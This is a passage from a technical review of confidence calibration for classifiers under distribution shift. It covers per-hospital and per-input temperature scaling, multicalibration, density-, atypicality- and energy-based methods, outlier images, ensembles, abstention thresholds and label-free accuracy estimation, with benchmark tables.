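1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled data from each hospital.
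2. Run the network on each hospital's images and store its internal features. Pair every image's features with its hospital's temperature.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. For a new image from any hospital, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

They compared this with one pooled temperature on datasets they had not used for calibration. For a ResNet-50, average ECE fell from 13.8 to 5.3 points on cell images from new laboratory batches (RxRx1), even though only four batches were available for calibration. It fell much less on unseen ImageNet-C corruptions (from 5.7 to 4.6) and landmark photographs (from 10.8 to 9.8). A vision transformer hardly benefited on ImageNet-C.

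Gong and colleagues tried a similar regression, which did worse on DomainNet than a single pooled temperature (9.3 points against 7.8). They fitted it to only eight or nine cluster averages, while Yu and colleagues used every calibration image, which may explain the difference. A linear regression can also predict a temperature near or below zero for an unusual input, so a developer should set a lower limit.

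Extra labelled datasets could instead go into the training data, where they might make the classifier more accurate. Calibration needs far fewer examples than training. Gong and colleagues used only 20% of each Office-Home style chosen for calibration, so a developer can often train on most of a dataset and reserve the rest for calibration. However, the network will then classify the reserved images more accurately than images from a hospital it has never seen, so the fitted temperature may be too low.

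### Calibrating on many groups at once

Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For a medical classifier, the collection might include patients over 65, women, patients scanned on one particular machine, and every combination of these. The idea comes from fairness research, but it also protects against shifts that change how common the groups are.

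In the earlier example, clear and blurred photographs all had a confidence of 0.9. If "clear" and "blurred" are among the groups, a multicalibrated predictor has to assign each group a confidence equal to its accuracy, which is 0.98 for clear photographs and 0.58 for blurred ones. When blurred photographs rise from 20% to 80% of the total, average confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.66, and so does accuracy. The two would also match for any other mixture, so the developer does not need to know in advance which one will occur.

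Formally, let f(x) be the predicted probability that an answer is right, and let y be 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The predictor is multicalibrated over a class H of functions, with tolerance α, if

|E_p[h(x, f(x)) (f(x) − y)]| < α for every h in H

A function h can pick out a group, a range of predictions, or both. It can also be an importance weight w, which under covariate shift turns an average over the source into one over the target:

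E_q[f(x) − y] = E_p[w(x) (f(x) − y)]

so if w belongs to H, the average error on the target is below α. Importance weighting estimates w for one target, while multicalibration covers every w in the class without seeing a target. For calibration at each level of confidence, H must also contain w restricted to each range of predictions.

Kim, Kern and colleagues established the link in *Universal Adaptability* (2022). *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes their goal as a predictor whose estimate of the average outcome has little bias under a broad class of unknown covariate shifts. According to *HappyMap* (2023), they proved that such a predictor does about as well as reweighting with the best function in the class, even though reweighting requires target data. This guarantee concerns the average outcome, so it does not by itself ensure that predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are calibrated.

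Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, extend the guarantee to calibration within groups on the target. They analyse an algorithm that repeatedly corrects an existing predictor:

1. Fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the predictor's remaining errors on labelled source data. Do this separately for different ranges of predictions.
2. On separate validation data, find the fitted correction that matches the remaining errors most closely.
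3. If even this match is below the tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, subtract a small multiple of the correction from the predictions and return to step 1.

Their bound on the target error is α plus a constant times the distance between the true weights and the closest weights in the class. A class that includes age and scanner type protects against a change in either, but may not help much with a new kind of blur.

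The guarantee is weaker for rare groups, even when the class includes them. If a group makes up a share s of the source data, the guarantee limits its average error to α/s. With α = 0.002, the limit is 0.01 for a group that makes up 20% of the data, but 0.2 for one that makes up 1%.

In Ye and Li's simulations, corrections based on decision trees clearly reduced error on shifted data, while constant and linear corrections helped little. None of the corrections helped much without the variables that defined the groups. Using more groups and finer ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly reduce overall accuracy. Running the algorithm for too long overfitted the data, so Ye and Li recommend using cross-validation to decide when to stop.

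The simulations used tables with seven input variables, and Kim and colleagues tested their method on health surveys. This approach is harder to apply to image classifiers, because raw pixels don't provide useful groups. A developer would have to define groups from network features or from records such as the scanner and the patient's age. Ye and Li's theory also covers only predictors that output a single number, so for a classifier with many classes, the developer would need to treat "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes, as above.

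### Changing the training instead

Recent methods also try to make the network itself better calibrated under unknown shifts. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some training images, because noise and changes in texture mostly affect it. This alone can make the network underconfident on clean images, so each training step also removes any part of the update that would worsen calibration on them.

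On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the method lowered a DenseNet-121's ECE from 23.5 to 9.0 points. On unseen Office-Home styles, it lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 36.5 to 20.4, but ordinary training followed by temperature scaling reached 15.1. Adding temperature scaling to the method gave 13.9, so retraining improved on temperature scaling alone by only about one point. BSCE-GRA, a 2025 method that adjusts each example's influence on training according to its uncertainty, reached 15.3 with temperature scaling.

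The benefit of varied training data can be narrow. In the same study, AugMix lowered ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 23.5 to 11.0 points but raised it from 12.2 to 17.0 on tissue slides from a new hospital.

### Choosing the calibration data

A calibrator covers only shifts that resemble the data used to fit it, so the choice should start from the changes the developer expects.

If image quality is likely to decline, the calibrator can be fitted on damaged copies of the calibration images, which are easy to make and need no new labels. The severity of the damage should match the expected conditions. Using ten levels of damage, with the most severe reducing accuracy to chance, makes sense only if nearly unrecognizable images will be common. With a large calibration set, isotonic regression is the better choice, because temperature scaling fitted on noisy images loses its benefit on clean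 ones. If most inputs will be clean, and target images without labels will arrive later, the developer can prepare several temperatures and choose between them using the average confidence on those images.

If the classifier will be used at new hospitals, labelled data from several existing hospitals are much more useful for fitting the calibrator than data with artificial noise added. The developer can test this approach by leaving out one hospital at a time, fitting the calibrator on the others and measuring the signed calibration gap at the one left out. If the temperatures fitted separately to each hospital are similar, one pooled temperature is enough. If they differ widely, fitting a temperature to each cluster of similar hospitals or predicting it with a regression may help, provided the new hospital's cases are not much easier or harder to classify than those at all the existing hospitals.

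Multicalibration suits tabular data with recorded groups if the developer expects the mix of groups to change and has many labelled examples of each. Neither noise nor reweighted groups provide examples of what the classifier will get wrong on new subtypes, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. The most direct remedy is to hold some known subtypes out of training and include them in the calibration set. If no such subtypes are available, the developer can add unrelated outlier images instead.

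## Setting a separate temperature for each input

A single temperature cannot suit both clean and shifted inputs, so several methods calculate one for each input. They raise it for inputs that look unlike the training data, where classifiers tend to be overconfident, and keep it lower for familiar ones. These methods worked well on artificial corruptions. On natural shifts, however, a large study found that a single temperature did as well as the leading per-input method if the calibration set included some unrelated images, such as photographs of textures.

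### Density-aware calibration

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal features. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), works as follows:

1. Choose several layers of the network. Run the training images through it and store their features at each layer, scaled to the same length.
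2. For a new image x, find the distance sₗ(x) at each layer l to its k-th nearest training image.
3. Divide the image's logits by the temperature S(x) = w₀ + Σₗ wₗsₗ(x).

The developer fits the layer weights on the ordinary calibration set by minimising the squared error of the probabilities. The weights cannot be negative, so a greater distance never lowers the temperature. DAC does not change the predicted class, and the developer can then fit any standard calibrator to the rescaled logits.

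In the earlier two-class example, source images had a logit margin of 3 and needed a temperature of 1.37, while target images had a margin of 2.4 and needed a temperature of 3.6. If DAC uses one layer, where the distance s is 0.3 for source images and 0.9 for target images, then setting the temperature to S = 0.25 + 3.75s gives 1.375 and 3.625, almost exactly the temperatures needed.

The slope of 3.75 is hard to learn from source images alone. If distance mattered less among source images, the fit might instead give S = 1.075 + s. This formula works equally well at a distance of 0.3, but at 0.9 it gives a temperature of only 1.975 and a confidence of 0.77, when accuracy is 0.66. DAC therefore assumes that the relationship between distance and overconfidence holds beyond the source data.

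The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged over clean images and all five corruption severities. BiT-M and ViT-B had more pretraining data than the other networks.

| Data | Network | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | DAC, then ensemble temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
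| | VGG16 | 19.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| | DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| | BiT-M | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| | ViT-B | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary temperature scaling had already removed most of the error, and DAC removed about another half a point. DAC helped more on ImageNet-C, especially with BiT-M. ECE on clean images hardly changed. But on CIFAR-100-C, adding DAC to a calibrator based on a neural network raised a DenseNet-121's ECE from 11.0 to 15.0 points.

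Tomani and colleagues also found that a few hidden layers received the largest weights. The logits were never among them, which suggests that calibrators based only on logits miss useful information. The method requires the developer to store training features and search them for every new image. For ImageNet, features from 1% of the training images were enough.

### Atypicality-aware recalibration

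Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a probability density instead of a distance. They fit a Gaussian distribution for each class to the features in the network's second-to-last layer, with the same covariance for every class. The atypicality of an input is then

a(x) = −max_y log p(x|y)

It is high if the input would be unusual for every class. The recalibrated probabilities are

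log p_new(y|x) = φ(a(x)) log p(y|x) + S_y + constant, where φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a²

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier φ is the inverse of a temperature, so a smaller φ lowers confidence. S_y is an offset for class y and can change the predicted class. With K classes, the developer fits K + 3 numbers on the calibration set, using the same loss as temperature scaling.

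To test the method, the researchers divided ordinary test sets into fifths by atypicality. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the most and least typical fifths.

| Data (network) | Inputs | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | Atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Most typical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| | Least typical | 7.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (Wide ResNet-28) | Most typical | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
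| | Least typical | 14.2 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (Wide ResNet-28) | Most typical | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| | Least typical | 37.1 | 10.5 | 10.9 |

Temperature scaling left the largest errors on the least typical inputs. Atypicality-aware recalibration reduced them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100.

These are in-distribution results, so they are only indirect evidence about shift. If a classifier is calibrated at every level of atypicality, it stays calibrated under a shift that only makes unusual inputs more common. This is the same protection that multicalibration gives, with levels of atypicality as the groups. The protection does not extend to inputs more unusual than any in the calibration set, or to a shift that changes accuracy at a given level.

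Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their method, atypicality-aware recalibration, on skin photographs and measured calibration separately for groups of patients with different skin tones. Its ECE in the worst-calibrated group was 7.2 points, close to the 6.2 points that the other methods reached in their best group. One of those methods fitted a separate temperature for each skin tone, while atypicality-aware recalibration did not use skin tone.

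The class offsets matter most when some classes are rare in training. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, ECE for the rarest fifth of classes was 23.0 points with temperature scaling and 8.2 with the new method. Accuracy on those classes rose from 11% to 32%. Because the calibration and test sets both had balanced classes, much of this gain may come from correcting label shift with labelled target data rather than from using atypicality.

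### Energy-based scaling

The softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, recover this information with a quantity called the free energy:

F(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −2.41 for the first set of logits and −12.41 for the second. Networks tend to give familiar images a more negative energy. As the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images more strongly, the energy became less negative and accuracy fell.

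Their method turns the energy into a temperature:

1. Fit an ordinary temperature T₀ on the calibration set.
2. Add a small set of unrelated outlier images, which belong to none of the classifier's classes, so every answer on them is wrong.
3. Fit one Gaussian density, P_right, to the energies of correctly classified images. Fit another, P_wrong, to those of misclassified images and outliers.
4. For each image, use the temperature T(x) = T₀ − θ₁P_right(F(x)) + θ₂P_wrong(F(x)), where θ₁ and θ₂ minimise the squared error on the combined set.

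The temperature rises when an image's energy is typical of wrong answers and falls when it is typical of right answers. If the energy is far from both groups, both densities are close to zero and the temperature stays near T₀. The method could therefore fail to lower confidence on inputs very different from both groups.

The next table gives ECE in percentage points, again averaged over clean images and all five severities. The isotonic regression is the version that preserves the predicted class.

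| Data | Network | No calibrator | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Energy, no outliers | Energy, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | DenseNet-201 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| | VGG19 | 16.2 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-C | DenseNet-201 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| | ResNet-18 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, energy-based scaling achieved most of its improvement over temperature scaling even without outliers. On ImageNet-C, it outperformed temperature scaling only when the researchers added outliers. The improvements were much larger on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For DenseNet-201, switching from temperature scaling to energy-based scaling with outliers lowered ECE from 24.4 to 15.2 points on ImageNet-R and from 25.6 to 17.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

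The competing calibrators were fitted without the outlier images, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the energy formula and how much from the extra data.

Kim and Kwon found that adding DAC to the method lowered ECE from 11.9 to 9.0 points on CIFAR-100-C, but raised it from 6.0 to 7.8 on CIFAR-10-C and from 5.0 to 5.7 on ImageNet-C.

### A re-test on natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues gave other calibrators the same outlier images and tested them all on eight tasks with natural shifts.

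| Task | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17, 17 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| Entity30, 30 broad classes | Some subtypes of each class | Other subtypes |
| iWildCam, 182 classes | Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places |
| DomainNet, 345 classes | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |
| EMBED, breast density | One mammography scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first |
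| Chest X-rays, diseased or not | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Eye scans, severity of diabetic eye disease | United States | India and France |
| Camelyon, tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals |

For each task, they trained six network architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, or five for the medical tasks. They trained each network once with each of five losses, which produced 420 models across all tasks. The losses were the standard one, label smoothing, entropy regularization, the two combined, and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

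They then compared ten post-hoc calibration methods. These included temperature scaling, two kinds of isotonic regression and energy-based scaling, with and without outliers. The outliers were photographs from a dataset called Textures. For temperature scaling, the procedure was simple:

1. Add texture photographs equal to about 10% of the calibration set.
2. Give each one a label that spreads the probability evenly, 1/K for each of the K classes.
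3. Fit one temperature on the combined set.

On all eight tasks, the calibrators that used outliers gave the best results on shifted data, by both ECE and the Brier score. Temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent and at least as good as energy-based scaling. On natural shifts, the outlier images therefore explain the advantage of energy-based scaling better than the energy formula does. The formula may still help on corruptions like those in CIFAR-10-C.

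A statistical test supported this conclusion. It found significant differences between calibrators that used outliers and those that didn't, but none among those that did. The test could have missed modest differences, because it compared many combinations of loss and calibrator at once. Still, the result gives a developer little reason to choose a more complicated method than temperature scaling.

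DAC clearly improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and worsened calibration on Camelyon when combined with energy-based scaling or one form of isotonic regression. It may have made little difference on Living17 and Entity30 because, as Su and colleagues found, the network's features for unseen subtypes are not far from those of the training data, so DAC does not raise the temperature.

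### Why texture photographs can help a mammography model

Texture photographs help calibrate the network on mammograms from a new scanner, even though the two look nothing alike, because calibration only requires raising the single temperature. These outliers raise it because the network is often confident about them, while their labels assign equal probability to every class.

Suppose the network in the earlier two-class example gives the outliers the same logit margin as the source images. The fitted confidence is then the average target probability over the combined set, counting 0.90 for each source image and 0.50 for each outlier. With 10 outliers for every 100 source images, it is (100 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.50)/110 = 0.86.

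| Outliers per 100 calibration images | Temperature | Confidence on source data (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on target data (accuracy 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 2.09 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The outliers lower confidence on both source and target data. With 10 outliers, the gap on target data shrinks by about 4 points, and the classifier becomes underconfident by about 4 points on source data. With many classes, the outliers lower confidence further, because the confidence that fits their labels is 1/K instead of 0.5.

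This calculation depends only on the logits the outliers produce, not on what they show. This fits Roschewitz and colleagues' finding that outliers helped whether their features were close to or far from those of the task's images. Kim and Kwon likewise found almost no difference between using textures and using photographs of house numbers as outliers.

The content of the outlier images still matters indirectly, because textures would hardly change the temperature if the network already gave them nearly equal class probabilities. The outliers therefore lower confidence more for a network that is overconfident on unfamiliar images. Roschewitz and colleagues did not compare using outliers with raising the temperature by a fixed amount, so it is unclear how much this adaptation to the network helps.

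Like fitting a calibrator on noisy images, the method implicitly assumes that the shift will cause overconfidence, and it has a similar drawback. On several tasks, the calibrators with outliers had much lower ECE on target data but substantially higher ECE on source data. The method would also worsen calibration if the classifier were already underconfident on the target data.

The share of outliers controls this trade-off. Kim and Kwon used 100 outliers with 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR-10 and 3,500 with 12,500 for ImageNet, but did not explain these numbers. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best share varied between tasks, but for most calibrators and tasks, no other share they tried did better than a 10% share on both source and target data.

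### Training losses and pretrained networks

Without a calibrator, networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularization usually had the lowest ECE under shift. They also had the lowest Brier score on six of the eight tasks, and neither technique was as consistent alone. Under shift, their raw probabilities did not differ significantly from those of any calibrator fitted with outliers. This is useful when a developer controls the training but cannot add a calibrator afterwards.

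After recalibration, none of the special losses consistently beat the standard loss. A developer who plans to recalibrate therefore has little reason to use a special one.

Fine-tuned pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and they also benefited from outliers. On six of the eight tasks, temperature scaling with outliers gave them the lowest average of source and target ECE.

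Calibrators that can change the predicted class can also reduce accuracy. One form of isotonic regression tended to do so on both source and target data. In semantic segmentation, Kirscher and colleagues found that such calibrators, fitted on clean images, could greatly reduce the overlap between predicted and correct regions under strong corruption.

### Calibrate before averaging an ensemble

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks, whose average prediction is less confident when the members disagree. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than single networks with every calibration strategy, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks were the best overall. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging worked better on shifted data than fitting one to the average, though it often made calibration somewhat worse on source data.

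Outliers often raised the ensembles' ECE. They did so under shift on the eye scans, mammograms and tissue slides, and raised it even more on source data. The two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose three networks have the same accuracy and confidence as before, but make their mistakes independently. The table gives the signed gaps.

| Classifier | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
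| One network, temperature scaling | 0 | +0.19 |
| One network, 10% outliers | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Ensemble, members calibrated first | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Ensemble, members calibrated with 10% outliers | −0.17 | −0.06 |

For a single network, the outliers reduce overconfidence on the target data. The ensemble is already slightly underconfident on that data, so the outliers increase its calibration error. Real networks share many of their mistakes, so averaging lowers their confidence less than in this example. If they share most of their mistakes, the ensemble may remain overconfident and outliers may still help.

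An ensemble can still be badly calibrated at a new hospital. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.228 for an ensemble applied unchanged to 614 images from an external dataset. About 39% of the nodules were malignant, so predicting a 39% chance of malignancy for every nodule would have given a Brier score of about 0.237, only slightly worse than the ensemble's.

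### Newer methods

No one seems to have directly replicated Roschewitz and colleagues' study yet, but researchers have continued to develop methods that set a temperature for each input. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) bases the temperature on the gap between an input's logits. It reports better calibration on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch than with a single temperature, but its comparison does not include temperature scaling with outliers.

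*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead sets each input's temperature by the rank of its confidence, with lower ranks getting higher temperatures. Ranks stay stable if a shift rescales all the logits, which the paper presents as an advantage. But if accuracy falls while the ranks stay the same, the temperatures won't rise as they should.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea behind DAC to 3D object detection. It adjusts the temperature according to how densely the calibration data cover the region around a detected object's features. That density changed steadily as the researchers altered image brightness, so it can be used to detect at least this kind of shift.

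A fair test of any of these methods would compare it with a single temperature fitted to the same data, including outliers, and evaluate both on natural shifts. It would also report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on source data, because a method that lowers confidence on every input can appear to detect the shifted ones.

### Choosing for one model or an ensemble

For a single classifier, a good starting point is a pretrained network fine-tuned with the standard loss. If the developer expects shifts that cause overconfidence, they can fit one temperature on the calibration set plus 10% texture photographs. If nearly all inputs will resemble the source data, ordinary temperature scaling is better, because adding the texture photographs would make the classifier underconfident on most inputs. Ideally, the developer fits both temperatures and compares their signed gaps on source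 data and on at least one natural shift similar to the expected one.

DAC is worth trying if that test still shows overconfidence and the shifted images lie farther from the training images than ordinary test images do. A change of scanner may create this difference in distance. A new subtype may not, and DAC would then give the shifted images about the same temperatures as ordinary ones.

If the developer can run several networks, the best approach is to fine-tune at least three, fit an ordinary temperature for each, and average their probabilities. The developer should leave out the outliers and not fit another temperature to the average, unless calibration on source data matters more than calibration under shift. If labelled target images are available, the developer can use them to check whether this ensemble is still overconfident.

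## Abstention thresholds and checks in deployment

After a shift, a system that answers only above a confidence threshold can abstain more often and still make far more mistakes than its developer promised. Recalibration changes how many inputs the system answers, but adjusting a single temperature does little to help it select the inputs it will classify correctly. Unlabelled data can provide a rough estimate of how much performance has dropped. A few dozen labels from the target distribution are often enough to reveal a problem, but many more are needed to prove that the system is safe.

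### What a fixed threshold does under shift

Suppose a developer promises an error rate of at most 5% on the inputs a classifier answers. A confidence threshold of 0.9 meets this limit on source data, and the developer keeps that threshold after the data shifts.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 700 | 550 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 99 |
| Error rate among answers | 4% | 18% |

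Coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, falls from 70% to 55%. This drop alone doesn't show that the system has become suitably cautious, because coverage doesn't measure how many answers are right. If the classifier were calibrated on the target data, at least 90% of the answers above the threshold would be right.

The next table divides the 550 target answers by confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
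|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 160 | 33 | 21% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 140 | 56 | 40% |

Raising the threshold to 0.99 would bring the error rate back to 4%, but the system would answer only 250 inputs instead of 700. The developer would also need target labels to find the new threshold.

Some methods choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. These guarantees apply to the distribution of the calibration data, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports results under a different distribution, using CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers under the old policy were right. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, at 45.5% coverage.

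A safety margin can keep errors within a set limit under a moderate shift. *CARE* (2026) took thresholds for catching omissions in medical summaries that were set on one dataset and applied them to another, with an error limit of 15%. Errors stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had kept errors well below the limit on their original data, which left room for errors to rise. *CARE* still recommends recalibrating for a new kind of data, because the guarantee no longer applies there.

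### Ranking and calibration

The trade-off between coverage and error depends on how well confidence ranks the inputs. A system that ranks nearly all its right answers above its wrong ones can reach a low error rate at high coverage, even if all its confidence scores are too high.

In a two-class task, a single temperature never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, because a larger difference between the two logits means higher confidence at every temperature. If the example has two classes, dividing the logits by 2.09 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.90. Keeping the threshold at 0.9 then selects the same 250 answers as raising the original threshold to 0.99. Temperature scaling can therefore make a threshold meaningful, but it cannot achieve a better combination of coverage and error than changing the threshold on the original confidences could.

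With more than two classes, changing the temperature can reorder inputs by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose a classifier with 11 classes gives two images a top logit of 3. For the first image, one other class has a logit of 2 and the rest have negligible probability. For the second, the other ten classes all have logits of 0.

| Temperature | Confidence, one strong rival | Confidence, ten weak rivals |
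|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

How much this matters depends on the network. Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested 84 ImageNet classifiers in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. The table shows the ranking error of two of these classifiers, where 0 is perfect ranking and 1 is random ranking.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.440 | 0.184 |
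| Temperature fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Temperature chosen for ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The last method subtracts the average logit and divides by a measure of the logits' size, which acts like a separate temperature for each input. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach a 2% error rate at any coverage before this correction, but reached it at 55.3% coverage afterwards. The researchers found considerable gains for 58 of the 84 networks, mostly those with less extreme confidences. They conclude that underconfidence may harm ranking more than overconfidence.

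The improvements also carried over to shifted images. At corruption severity 2, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. By abstaining on the images with the lowest confidence scores, it could regain its original accuracy while answering 52.3% of the images using the original confidence, or 58.6% using the normalised logits. Both percentages assume that someone already knows where to set the threshold for the corrupted images.

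Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare selective classifiers with an ideal that ranks every correct prediction above every incorrect one. With this ranking, a classifier that is right on 70% of inputs could answer 70% of them without a mistake. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but hardly moved the networks closer to the ideal, while ensembles of five networks came closest. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the distance from the ideal grew with severity. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for abstention because it gives many inputs the same confidence, which leaves the choice between them to chance.

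Per-input temperatures can change the trade-off even with two classes. In the earlier example, all the clear and blurred photographs had a confidence of 0.9, so no threshold could separate them. If a per-input method lowers confidence only on the blurred photographs, the system can abstain on those and classify the clear ones with an error rate of 2%.

This helps most when a system receives both ordinary and shifted inputs. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), half the test questions came from the language model's training dataset and half from another dataset. The model was too confident on the unfamiliar half, so wrong answers there ranked above right answers to familiar questions. Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a second classifier to predict whether each answer was right, using the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and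 answer.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second classifier, source data | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second classifier, source data and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The third dataset differed from both halves of the test, so examples of one kind of shift helped with another. The gap to a perfect ranking was still large, especially at 90% accuracy.

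### Accuracy against calibration

A developer may have to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks for a system that can abstain. The larger network's classification error was 8 percentage points lower than the smaller one's, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The penalty for a wrong answer was between 1 and 100 times the penalty for an abstention.

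The more accurate network had a lower cost at every abstention rate up to 70%, on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The result was the same for the other model families. Minderer and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate model for this kind of task, but note that real costs can be more complicated.

The comparison gave both networks the same abstention rate, so cost depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, not on whether answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The result supports choosing the more accurate model, but it does not support applying a fixed threshold to that model's confidences on new data without checking them first.

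### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels are often late or expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate target accuracy from the classifier's outputs alone. Suppose the classifier in the example has accuracy 0.88 and mean confidence 0.90 on all source inputs. On the target, its true accuracy is 0.70 and its mean confidence is 0.84. The table shows four methods applied to this case.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Assumption |
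|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average the target confidences | 0.84 | The signed gap is zero on the target |
| Difference of confidences | 0.88 − (0.90 − 0.84) | 0.82 | The signed gap is the same on source and target |
| Thresholded confidence | 88% of source confidences are above 0.7; count the share of target confidences above 0.7 | 0.75 | The share above this threshold still equals accuracy |
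| Agreement | Count how often two separately trained networks agree | 0.78 | They disagree as often as one of them is wrong |

The 0.7 in the third row is not an abstention threshold. Some answers above it are wrong and some below it are right, and the method assumes that there are equally many of each.

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues proposed estimating accuracy under shift from the difference of confidences, which is the fall in a network's mean confidence from the original data to the shifted data. They tested it on six natural shifts with 12 ImageNet networks. The estimated accuracy was off by an average of 23 points when they assumed no loss of accuracy, 9.2 when they used mean confidence, and 7.2 when they used the difference of confidences. A further version used artificial corruptions to learn how much accuracy falls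 for a given fall in confidence, which cut the error to 5.0 points. On ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because networks misclassify them, even this version was off by 38.9 points.

Garg and colleagues proposed thresholded confidence and compared it with the other methods. The table shows average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling on source data.

| Shift | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
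|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Living17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

The first two methods give similar results because temperature scaling reduces the source gap to almost zero, which makes their formulas nearly identical. Thresholded confidence did best in every row, but its error of 14.5 points on new subtypes is too large for most deployment decisions.

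The three confidence-based methods use only the distribution of confidences on the target data. If a shift replaces easy images with hard ones that receive the same confidences, the methods' estimates stay the same while accuracy falls. Agreement between networks can reveal such a shift if the networks disagree on the hard images, but not if they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes may explain the agreement method's poor result on the Amazon reviews, where the networks started from the same pretrained weights.

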